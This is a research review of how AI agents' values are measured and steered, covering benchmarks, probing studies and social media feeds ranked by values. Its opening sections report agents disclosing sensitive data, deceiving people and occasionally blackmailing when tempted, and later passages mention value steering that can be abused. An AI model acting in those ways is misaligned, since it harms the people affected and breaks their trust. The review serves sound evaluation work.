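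As an agent, GPT-4.1 took a risky action about six times as often as it called one ethical. The simpler formats point out the risky action in a short description, while the agent works through logs, messages and a list of tools. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of having more to attend to, though a real agent would face both.

Across 21 models, agents took a risky action in 20.9% of situations on average. Claude 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 10.7%, and the small Qwen3 1.7B had the highest, at 25.6%. The rate varied more by type of harm than by model. Agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the situations that tempted them to and deceived someone in 37.0%, but blackmailed someone in only 0.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training addresses blackmail unambiguously, whereas people consider sharing data under time pressure borderline acceptable.

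The researchers read 20 of the failures. In 16 of them, the agent had recognised the competing values but put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety, so better value detection would not have helped.

Chen and colleagues call this *intrinsic value misalignment*, meaning it comes from the agent's own decision process rather than from an attacker or a malfunction. But the researchers added a fact to every situation to make the risky action tempting, so the 20.9% rate is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. GPT-4o judged whether an action was risky, and people who checked 60 runs agreed with it 95% of the time.

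Instructing GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour lowered its rate of risky actions only slightly, from 20% to 17%. With the instruction, the agent stopped taking a risky action in about 8% of situations but started taking one in another 5%, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

### How Agent-ValueBench measures values

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried in *Agent-ValueBench* to measure agents' values more broadly than by counting harmful actions. They first gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and the models' priorities differed markedly between the two formats. They also offer a theorem, "Agent–LLM Value Non-Identity", but it proves less than its name suggests. It states that two ways of measuring values give the same profile exactly when they produce the same distribution of evidence.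 That would be true even if agents and models never differed, so the evidence that they do differ comes from the four-model comparison.

The benchmark has 394 environments in 16 domains. Each is a small program with its own records and tools, and the agent's actions change those records. Language models wrote the programs from tasks in older benchmarks, and automated testing and repair continued until each one ran correctly. Psychologists then reviewed 450 candidates and removed 56.

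A language model also wrote the tasks, each of which contains an unstated conflict between two values. Psychologists reviewed 5,120 of them, removed 785, and repaired or rewrote 693 of the remaining 4,335. A similar task for the home assistant might be to organise the woman's evening using tools for the lock, the weather and the phone, with no mention of independence or safety.

The benchmark takes its values from 28 psychological inventories, which have 332 dimensions in total. Dong and colleagues call each inventory a value system, although it only lists concepts and doesn't describe anyone's priorities. The inventories include Schwartz's values and the five original moral foundations. Others measure personality or beliefs about the world, so the benchmark also counts perfectionism and anxiety as values.

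Every task comes with two model solutions, one leaning towards each value, and a rubric that turns them into items a judge can score. The judge reads the agent's trajectory, meaning its full sequence of steps, and gives each item 0 (no support for the value), 1 (partial support) or 2 (clear support). *Value adherence* is the weighted result on a scale from 0 to 10:

*adherence = 10 × sum of (item weight × item score) / (2 × sum of item weights)*

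Suppose the rubric for independence has two items: opening the door when the woman asks (weight 3) and leaving the route to her (weight 2). The assistant scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so its adherence to independence is 10 × (6 + 2) / 10 = 8. If its adherence to safety on the same task is 4, independence wins that comparison.

The researchers calculate *value priority* from these wins and losses. For each agent and inventory, they fit a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used for comparisons between courses of action. The model gives each value a strength, which determines its rank. A value with twice the strength of another should win two thirds of their conflicts.

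A value's adherence score and its priority rank can differ. On an inventory of 14 everyday values, Claude Haiku 4.5 had its second-lowest adherence on health, at 3.5, but health ranked seventh in priority. Responsibility had an adherence of 6.8 but ranked only ninth. Adherence depends partly on how easy a task's items are to satisfy, while priority compares two values within the same task and adjusts for which other values each was compared with.

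### A similar profile across models

Fourteen models from ten families attempted the tasks in a plain ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including runs in other harnesses, the study collected more than 60,000 trajectories.

The models had broadly similar profiles. Among Schwartz's ten values, average adherence was highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49). It was lowest for hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23). Among the moral foundations, loyalty scored well above the rest at 8.01, and purity scored lowest at 5.04. On the everyday inventory, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14 models.

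Dong and colleagues also point out that the models' overall averages fall in narrow bands, such as 5.94 to 6.27 for the moral foundations. This is weaker evidence of similarity than the rankings, because each task sets two values against each other. An agent that supports one less will often support the other more, so the average over all values changes little whatever the agent prefers.

The shared rankings might also come partly from the tasks. If the loyal action is usually to do what the user asked, any competent agent will look loyal. Having people attempt the same tasks would help show how much of the profile comes from the models rather than the tasks.

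There were clear exceptions. GPT-5.4 Mini reversed the usual pattern, scoring 3.49 on care and 7.85 on purity. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09 on authority, while Grok 4.20 scored 7.80. Security and self-direction were both near the top, so the shared profile does not determine which should prevail when they conflict, as they do at the woman's front door.

### Changing only the harness

The researchers also ran three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, in three fuller harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. For each model and value, they calculated the difference between the highest and lowest adherence scores across the four harnesses. Of the 93 differences, 74% exceeded one point and 26% exceeded two.

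Chance explains only a small part of this. Adherence varied with a standard deviation of 0.31 points across repeated runs on subsets of the tasks. By a rough calculation, noise of that size alone would produce a gap of more than a point between the highest and lowest of four scores about a tenth of the time.

The rankings of values also changed, with conformity rising from seventh to second for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it ran in OpenClaw. A home assistant could therefore become more rule-bound after a software update its owner did not notice, even if its model and instructions stayed the same.

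The effect of a harness depends on the model, so a designer cannot measure it once and apply the same correction to every model. In Codex, GPT-5.4's adherence to closed-mindedness (unwillingness to have one's knowledge challenged) fell from 5.96 to 3.29, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 4.18 to 7.67. The study does not explain why. Each harness has its own instructions, tools and memory management, and changing these one at a time would show which ones matter.

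Dong and colleagues describe the shifts as comparable to the differences between model families, but they compare ranges for single values with differences between models' averages over many values, and averages vary less. On the everyday inventory, adherence to a single value differed by 1.6 to 4.5 points across the 14 models. The choice of model therefore probably matters at least as much as the choice of harness, although 14 models are also more likely than four harnesses to include an extreme score.

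### Steering with prompts and skills

The benchmark also tested whether agents follow values they are given. For each model, the researchers chose an order of the five moral foundations that differed greatly from the model's natural one. For GPT-5.4, the chosen order was care, authority, purity, loyalty and fairness.

The researchers gave the agents this order in two ways. One was a *skill*, a set of written instructions installed in the harness for the agent to use in its work. It defined each value, set out the order, gave rules for every kind of conflict and included worked examples. The other was one long prompt containing the same material. The table shows how many of the five values ended up at exactly the intended rank. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are calculated from the averages and the other two models' results.

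| Model | Prompt in plain ReAct | Skill in the model's best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 |

This count includes only values in exactly the right place, and a random order would put one there on average. The prompt looks almost useless by this measure, but it moved care from fifth to second place for GPT-5.4, closer to its target of first.

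The skill's advantage over the prompt in exact ranks came from GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed three values correctly with either the prompt or the skill, but the skill still changed its adherence more. Its adherence to purity, the value intended to rank first, stayed at 6.11 with the prompt and rose from 3.50 to 9.17 with the skill in Claude Code.

The comparison does not isolate what makes a skill effective. The prompt ran only in plain ReAct, while the skill ran in three other harnesses and its average uses each model's best result. Changing the harness shifts values even without new instructions, and choosing the best of three results raises the average. A fairer test would put the prompt and the skill in the same harness.

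The skill also closely matched the test. It named the benchmark, defined the values as the tasks did, and included an instruction to look for conflicts between values, which the agent would otherwise have to notice without prompting. The effect might be weaker if a family wrote an instruction such as "respect Mum's independence" in its own words.

The skill ranked values in a strict order. This suits a test of rankings, but a ranking cannot express how much independence the woman would give up for safety. She would need to give the agent instructions about trade-offs, and a test that changes only the weight given to each value could show whether the agent followed them. Anyone able to install a skill could replace her priorities with their own, and Dong and colleagues warn that people could use such steering to push agents towards harmful values.

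### Synthetic tasks and a model as judge

Two of the 14 models helped build the test they took. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the rubrics and judged every trajectory, including its own. Across three of the personality inventories, DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest adherence on 23 of 84 dimensions, where an equal share would be six. As judge, it may have counted its own style as good evidence, or it may do more in each task and so satisfy more items. Scoring the same trajectories with a judge from another model family would help distinguish these explanations.

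The human checks are more extensive than in most such benchmarks. Psychologists rated a sample of tasks 4.23 out of 5 for realism. Six of them also read unlabelled pairs of model solutions, and their individual guesses about which value a solution favoured were correct 93.8% of the time. However, the solutions were meant to illustrate those values, so they were probably easier to interpret than an ordinary agent's behaviour.

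To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same rubrics, and they agreed with the judge in 92% of cases on which value the agent favoured, or that it favoured neither. This shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as people do, but not that the rubrics measure the right things. In a separate check, people judged 300 real trajectories as a whole, and their verdicts matched the rubric's in 91.3% of cases, which is better evidence that the scores reflect what a human reader would see.

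The benchmark therefore seems fairly good at measuring which value an agent favoured in a simulated task, but the agent might act differently when the records belong to real patients. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 either that its situation was real or that it was a simulation. It took risky actions in 21.25% of 400 situations when told they were real and in 18.75% when told they were simulated. This difference of ten situations is too small to settle whether the model's belief that a situation is real affects its actions.

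### Information that a model holds but does not use

An experiment by a different Luo from ValuePilot's suggests that a model's internal activity can register the danger of the ice without the model taking it into account. Looking inside the model may therefore not replace behavioural tests.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Aghzal and colleagues, 2026) uses "value" in the reinforcement-learning sense, meaning the payoff an agent can expect from an action. It does not cover human values such as security or fairness, but its result matters here because an agent could fail to use information about human values in the same way.

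Researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in two simulations. In one, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with obstacles and can see only the neighbouring squares. In the other, it shops on an imitation website and earns a reward for buying a product that fits the request. The agents often went back and forth without progress, even after they had seen enough to choose better.

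A language model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer as it works. The researchers trained a *probe*, a formula that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict which action had the best prospects. For the grid, the correct action was the move with the shortest remaining route on the map so far. For the shop, they let the model continue 40 times from each product link and averaged the rewards.

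In the grid, the probe identified the best move from the agent's internal activity while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58% of the positions tested, depending on the model. The agent chose the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8%. When the agent made a bad move, the probe identified the right one at least 95% of the time. In the shop, the figures for the first two cases were 40 to 44% and 8 to 13%, respectively.

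A probe can find information in a model's internal activity that the model doesn't use, because researchers train the probe on the right answers and it can combine the numbers in ways the model does not. In the same way, a visitor could work out from a home assistant's temperature log that the path must be icy, even if the assistant's software never uses the log to decide about the door. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present. To find out whether it affects the model's choice, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the choice changes.

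Luo and colleagues therefore tried such changes. Pushing the numbers in the direction that the probe reads as "better" had limited and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. They then used a different direction, learned from how the model's activity naturally differs when the prospects of its options differ. This shifted choices more consistently, especially in the later layers. Random changes of the same size did not have the same consistent effect.

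Combining the two methods improved the agents' results. The probe picked the better action, and the learned change nudged the model towards it. The smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's average reward in the shop rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The models already held useful information but had not fully used it.

All three models are small by current standards, and expected payoff is much easier to define than independence or safety. To look for human values inside a model, a designer would first need reliable labels for them, which are hard to get when readers disagree. The failures that Chen and colleagues read do show a similar pattern in plain text, where most of the agents recognised the competing values but then put efficiency or convenience first.

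A separate value component would not solve this problem, because the language model that supplies its ratings could still represent the ice internally and omit it from its answer. If a probe found a signal for danger inside the home assistant, its designer would still need to strengthen and weaken that signal to see whether the decision about the door changed.

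## What has been shown with real people and live systems?

In most of the experiments so far, agents chose between invented options, and their choices affected no one. Social media offers a more realistic test. A platform such as X (formerly Twitter) has far more posts than anyone can read, so a program decides which to show first, mostly favouring those predicted to get clicks, likes or shares. Researchers have tried replacing that ranking with one based on explicit values, using language models to detect the values in real posts.

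### Ranking a feed by values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that goes through most of the steps of a value-driven agent:

1. A browser extension collects posts from a person's "For You" feed, which X's own program selects.
2. GPT-4o reads each post, including any images, along with definitions of Schwartz's nineteen values and two labelled examples. It rates how strongly the post supports each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly).
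3. Each value gets a weight from −1 (show less of this) to 1 (show more).
4. The system gives each post a weighted sum of its ratings and sorts the posts by these totals. Posts with equal totals stay in the order X gave them.

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and stimulation −0.5. The posts and ratings below are invented.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Stimulation | Score |
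|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour runs a marathon for a hospice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A friend announces a promotion | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A stranger mocks people who volunteer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A skier jumps off a cliff | 0 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The post mocking volunteers ranks above the skier, even though it attacks the value this person cares about most. The scale has no negative ratings, so a post that contradicts a value gets the same 0 as an unrelated post. The system therefore detects when a post promotes a value but not when it demotes one. A home assistant with this scale could not tell a plan that endangers the woman from one that doesn't affect her safety.

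To check the labels, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used about 4,500 posts from the study by Epstein and colleagues, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. GPT-4o did worse than individual people on three values. The paper's text lists these as stimulation, hedonism and achievement, but its detailed results show personal security instead of hedonism, with an average error of 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for an individual.

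A small average error does not guarantee good detection. Any given value is absent from most posts, so a program that rated every post 0 would also have a small error on a rare value.

### Whether people could recognise their feeds

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The system then ranked about 270 posts from each person's feed by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants saw the top 20 next to the top 20 of the same posts in X's order, without labels, and chose the feed with more content reflecting that value. Each person did this four times, with a different value each time.

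They chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%. If people either recognised the feed or guessed, they recognised it in about half the trials. The results varied widely between values, and some of the groups were small:

| Value | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity–rules | 16 | 93.8% |
| Benevolence–caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universalism–concern | 55 | 89.1% |
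| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Self-direction–thought | 84 | 72.6% |
| Security–personal | 36 | 69.4% |
| Self-direction–action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 17 | 47.1% |

The two values in conflict at the woman's front door, personal security and self-direction–action, are both in the lower half. Poor detection could explain this, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are harder to explain to participants, and that X's ranking may already favour values such as self-direction, which would make the two feeds look more alike.

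The second experiment let 250 people set the weights with sliders and watch their feed change. Depending on their group, they could move one to five sliders or all nineteen. They then saw feeds of new posts and tried to pick the one ranked by their own settings. They were right 63.4% of the time, which is the rate expected if they recognised the feed in only about a quarter of the trials and guessed in the rest.

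People who had changed exactly one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had changed more. Accuracy differed little among people who had changed two or more. The researchers compared one slider with several after noticing the drop, and their main analysis found no significant trend with the number of sliders.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think that several values are harder to keep in mind at once. A feed that balances five values may also lack an obvious theme, even if it suits the person well. A smaller follow-up with 69 people used a random shuffle of the posts as the alternative, instead of X's order. People with one slider were then right 71.1% of the time, and people with all nineteen were right 69.4% of the time. Part of the difficulty may therefore have come from the comparison with X's feed, which perhaps already reflects some of what people want.

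### What people want to see and what they value

The weights people chose for their feeds matched their personal values only loosely. Among the 47 participants who could move every slider, the average correlation between the weights and the questionnaire answers was 0.39.

Interviews with 13 other people suggest why. One of them cared about nature but turned the nature slider down, expecting other users of X to "amplify the worst part" of any discussion about it. Another turned achievement up to get more posts about AI. Their settings depended on what X is like and what they use it for. An assistant that used someone's feed weights to make decisions about their front door could therefore get that person's priorities badly wrong.

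The paper also reports that people's weights followed Schwartz's circle, meaning that the weights of neighbouring values tended to rise or fall together. Its evidence is a correlation of −0.15 between two values' relative position on the circle and the product of their weights. But the printed formula for position gives neighbouring values the highest number, so a negative correlation would mean that people tended to combine opposing values. This is probably a misprint, and the relationship is weak either way.

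Value-based ranking put posts in an order almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. The posts that X ranked highest expressed pleasure and novelty more strongly than any other values, while people mostly set their own feeds to show more concern for others and openness to change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone does not support that conclusion, because ranking posts by something irrelevant, such as their length, could also give a correlation near zero.

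### Alexandria

Participants in those experiments viewed their feeds on a separate website that imitated X. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that reorders the feed on X itself while the person is using it. Users can raise or lower as many of its 78 values as they like.

The researchers started with 145 values from six lists. Three came from psychology and the study of cultures, including Rokeach's survey and Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and three from research on online platforms. Two researchers removed values that a program cannot judge from a single post, such as users' control over the recommender system, which left 111. A language model then labelled posts from 100 people's feeds, and the researchers merged values whose labels correlated at 0.6 or more.

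This procedure merges values that tend to appear in the same posts, even if they mean different things. The final list also includes items that are values only in a loose sense, such as "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots". Unlike Schwartz's theory, the list does not specify which values support or oppose each other.

When someone opens X, the extension collects about 70 posts. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rates each post 0, 1 or 2 on every value the person has selected, and a weighted sum of the ratings determines the order. This takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent loading posts from X, which is tolerable for a feed but far too slow for braking decisions in a vehicle.

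The researchers checked the labels for 12 values, using about 30 posts for each. In 81.2% of cases, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the average of five people on whether a value was present. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for biological needs. On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's average error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for an individual person.

The model probably misses a larger share of relevant posts in ordinary use than it did in this sample. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of posts the model had rated 0, 1 and 2, so that rare values appeared often enough to test. By a rough calculation from the results for each value, people saw the value in about a quarter of the posts the model had rated 0. In an ordinary feed, far more than a third of posts would get a 0 for most values, so the extension may miss many of the posts a user asked for.

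In one of two studies of how people used the extension, 12 people tried one of the six original lists and then the full library during interviews. Ten preferred the library, but some of that preference may have come from practice, because everyone tried the library second.

The second study was an experiment in which 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 with the full library and the rest with one of the six lists. Among people with a single list, 84 named a value they had wanted but could not find, and the library contained a counterpart for 55 of those requests. This is fairly good evidence that a short list leaves out things people care about.

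Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the library lets people express their wishes more precisely. People who chose from a shorter list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those who used the library gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that library users chose more specific values instead, such as tolerance or compassion. But these users may also have given equality less attention because they had ten minutes to look through 78 values. The experiment recorded which values people selected but did not test whether they preferred the resulting feeds to X's.

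### Recognition, preference and benefit

A person can correctly recognise a feed full of other people's achievements and feel worse after reading it, so recognition does not measure benefit. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring benefit by asking people which feed they preferred. They used guided interviews to help people notice gaps in what they had asked for, then built custom feeds from the interviews for Bluesky, a platform that lets users choose their own ranking. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from their own written descriptions. Interviews may therefore also be better than sliders for finding out what someone wants from a value-driven agent, although the study did not compare the two.

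Two field experiments measured how changes to a feed affected people's feelings, rather than which feed they preferred. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, followed 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to detect posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

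Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 points warmer and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. While people were using the feed, seeing fewer also reduced anger by about five points and sadness by about four on a similar scale, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A ranking can therefore change how people feel without their noticing, so asking them whether they noticed an effect is a poor substitute for measuring it.

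Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Each person saw either their usual feed or one changed by one of five rankings. Some rankings raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and others added reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, and time on X rose slightly. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Their well-being did not measurably change.

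Society may gain from that trade, but it would be a doubtful result for an agent meant to serve one person's values. In both field experiments, researchers chose the goal and applied it to everyone in a group, whatever their priorities. The experiments with personal weights accounted for individual priorities, but each participant used the system in a single session, and the researchers did not measure how it affected participants' lives.

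A study combining the two designs would give people their own value settings for several months and compare their well-being with a control group's. It could also show whether people keep using a feed based on values they endorse or gradually go back to the one that holds their attention. Their settings might need to change over that time, and *Compass* (2026) proposes using people's reflections to keep their feeds aligned continuously.

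### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* examined the values a chatbot expresses in ordinary use. Researchers at Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models did the analysis, listing the values each answer expressed.

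The study counts any consideration that appears to influence an answer as a value, which is much broader than a lasting idea of what is desirable. The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Others were especially common in certain subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

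Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. It reframed them in another 6.6%, acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting a different way to look at it. Strong resistance occurred mostly when users seemed to want harmful or explicit content.

This evidence comes from real users on a larger scale than in any of the feed studies, but it doesn't show an agent using values to make decisions. The researchers analyzed the conversations after they had ended, so the detected values could not affect Claude's answers. Claude also had no list of weights for each user. Instead, the results helped people make decisions. Rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" pointed to possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, which the researchers reported to Anthropic's safety teams.

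The study also cannot show that a value caused an answer. Claude may mention boundaries in relationship advice because most writing on the subject does, whether or not it would favour boundaries when they conflict with something else.

Using such a detector to guide answers would also require more consistent detection. One prompt detected values expressed by the user in 45.1% of conversations, while another, which classified how Claude responded to users' values, detected them in 64.3%. The first prompt counted only values that users stated outright, which may explain the gap. Even so, an agent using the second prompt would take users' values into account in many conversations where an agent using the first would detect none.

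### From ranking posts to acting

None of these studies put a value-driven agent in charge of a robot, a vehicle or someone's care. Their results are hard to transfer to such agents, whose mistakes can do more serious harm. A reader can scroll past a post that a program misjudged, but the woman may break a hip if the home assistant misjudges the ice.

A ranking program also works only with the posts it receives. When nobody in a feed had written about achievement, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system could not show any posts about it, however high its weight. The home assistant can do better by coming up with a new option, such as unlocking the door and ringing the daughter later, but then it has to judge whether the plan will work, an ability the feed experiments do not test.

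If people click on the posts that their value settings bring to the top of their feed, X's program may learn to supply more posts like those. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise this possibility, but their single sessions were too short to detect it. Tests that replay recorded behaviour, such as CVABench, cannot detect this kind of feedback either.

People may also judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tried a way to collect these later judgements from eight people who used chatbots in their everyday work for two weeks. A browser extension asked them to reflect right after a conversation and again when they dealt with email on a related subject. The chatbots did not use explicit values, and eight people are too few to measure an effect. But a home assistant could use the same method, asking the woman about its decision when it unlocks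 the door and again when she returns from the shop.

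## What evidence would show that an agent acts independently and adapts?

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez conclude that automatic value detection gives their voting agent "greater independence" and lets it judge real-time situations and respond as conditions change. They tested neither claim in their simulations, where every agent read the same two party summaries and only the voters' priorities differed. They leave practical uses, such as a traffic light or a chatbot, to future work. To test claims like these, researchers need to specify which work the agent does without people and how its choices should change if it adapts.

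### Independence, job by job

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers let it operate without its user's involvement. It describes five roles for the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission, and an observer just watches.

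Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a simple calculator program that runs unattended has a lot. A front door that unlocked at random would also need no human help, so rare human involvement is not evidence of good decisions.

Judging autonomy by the user's role also misses work that people do before the agent starts. In the simulated election, people chose the parties, supplied the summaries and set the weights, but the voting agent still looks highly autonomous by this measure because no user takes part. Dividing a decision into six jobs and identifying who does each one is more informative.

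| Job | Voting agent | ValuePilot | ValuePlanner | Feed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the options | Researchers | Researchers | Language model, within limits set by the designers | X's program |
| Describe them | Researchers | Researchers | Simulator, in terms the designers defined | People who post on X |
| Name the values at stake | Classifier trained on labelled text | Network trained on GPT-4's ratings, which people reviewed | Language model | Language model |
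| Set the weights | Researchers | The person whose choices it predicts | Researchers | Users |
| Act | Agent, in a simulated election | Nobody, because it only ranks actions | Agent, in a simulated home | Program reorders the feed |
| Check the result | Researchers | Researchers, using people's own rankings | Language models, with some human checks | Users and researchers |

Automatic value detection replaces people in only one row. In the simulated election, it saved people from making 38 judgements, 19 for each party. It would save far more for a traffic light, because the situation changes constantly, but another program would still have to describe the junction in words every few seconds.

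Even ValuePlanner, which does the most on its own, relies on its designers for the objects, the possible actions and the weights. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A value-driven agent need not aim for full autonomy. If the home assistant chose the woman's weights for her, it would be more independent but would no longer be acting on her values.

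Researchers can test independence one job at a time by having people do the job in one run and the agent in another, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. For value detection in the election, several people would rate the two party summaries on the nineteen values, and the same formula would turn those ratings into votes. If few votes changed, the agent could manage that decision without human labels. Once an agent is in use, researchers could log each time people correct a description, change a rating or overrule a choice, to see which jobs people still do.

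### A definition of adaptation that an agent can fail

Almost any change in an agent's behaviour can look sensible afterwards, so a useful definition of adaptation has to specify in advance what would count as failure. An agent adapts if, after a change in its circumstances that it did not encounter during design, its choices move in the direction its value system predicts, or stay the same if no change is predicted.

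Suppose the council digs a trench across the pavement in July. People who know the street then rate how the trench affects each plan. The table uses invented numbers to compare the woman, whose weights are 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for safety, with a neighbour whose weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Plan | Independence | Safety before | Safety after | Woman's score | Neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
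| Unlock | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.44, then 0.24 | 0.62, then 0.52 |
| Unlock, ring family if late | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.36, then 0.28 | 0.48, then 0.44 |

The trench should make the assistant switch to the plan with the phone call for the woman, but it should not change the assistant's choice for the neighbour. An assistant that ignores the trench gets the woman's case wrong, and one that becomes cautious at any mention of roadworks gets the neighbour's wrong. If the council only repaints a nearby lamp post, the assistant should not change either choice.

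The researchers must collect the ratings behind the prediction from people before the agent chooses. If they used the agent's own ratings, its choice would almost always match the prediction, because the agent calculates its choice from those ratings. An assistant that missed the trench would then pass the test.

Researchers should report both how often the agent changes its choice when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't. An agent with rates of 70% and 15% distinguishes the cases fairly well, while one that always switches scores 100% on both and doesn't distinguish them at all. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so researchers should repeat some cases unchanged and count how often the choice changes.

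It is hard to find a change that is new to a language model, because its training text probably describes trenches, ice and most other hazards. A workable standard is to count a change as new if it appears nowhere in the instructions, labelled examples, symbols or test cases that the designers used. By that standard, ValuePlanner is not adapting when it responds sensibly to exhaustion, because its designers foresaw that condition and built energy and hunger into the program.

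A claim about real-time situations also needs a time limit. Researchers would have to measure the delay between an event and the agent's new choice, and check that the choice still makes sense when the agent makes it. The voting agent can detect an event only if someone gives it a new text.

### Tests and what each one rules out

An agent can make good choices for reasons unrelated to its value system. Each test below rules out a different explanation.

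| Test | Result to look for | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the weights | Choices move as predicted | The agent gives everyone the same sensible answer |
| Reword the options but keep their content | Choices stay the same | The agent reacts to the wording |
| Withhold human labels | Choices are about as good | The agent needs people to name the values |
| Use new people and settings | Accuracy falls only slightly | The designers tuned the agent to one group or test |
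| Remove the value component from the same model | Choices get worse | The language model would have done as well alone |
| Run a preregistered field study with logged decisions | The agent meets targets set in advance | Success came from artificial conditions or selective reporting |

Changing the weights on an agent's values is the easiest of these tests to run. Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner by keeping the starting state fixed and shifting weight from one value to another in steps of 0.1. As weight moved between hedonism and stewardship, the agent's plans gained more on one value and less on the other. But passing this test does not show that an agent understands the values, because an agent that mistook independence for power would still respond to the weight on independence.

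Before the rewording test, independent readers have to agree that both versions state the same facts. "Let her walk to the shop on ice" mentions a danger that "let her go to the shop" leaves out, so an agent could be right to choose differently. A fairer pair would be "she walks to the shop on an icy pavement" and "the pavement is icy, and she goes to the shop on foot".

Researchers can withhold human labels in two ways. They can have the agent decide without people rating the options at that point, as the voting agent's designers did. They can also give the agent a value theory for which nobody has labelled training text, such as the four principles of medical ethics. The second method is closer to what a hospital would need.

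Testing an agent with new people matters because test groups are often narrow. Three quarters of the 40 people in ValuePilot's test had at least a bachelor's degree, and only one was aged 51 to 60, the oldest group that Luo and colleagues mention. They acknowledge that the results need to be confirmed among rural and less educated people. The test also provides little evidence of how well the system would predict the choices of an 84-year-old woman who is afraid of falling.

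ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 does not show what explicit values contributed, because the two systems also differ in training, formula and how much the researchers tuned them. A cleaner comparison would test two versions of a system that both use GPT-5. In the first, GPT-5 would rate each action on each value, and ValuePilot's formula would select an action from those ratings. In the second, GPT-5 would receive the same information about the person and choose an action directly. Both versions should run in the same harness, since changing the harness alone can shift the values a model acts on.

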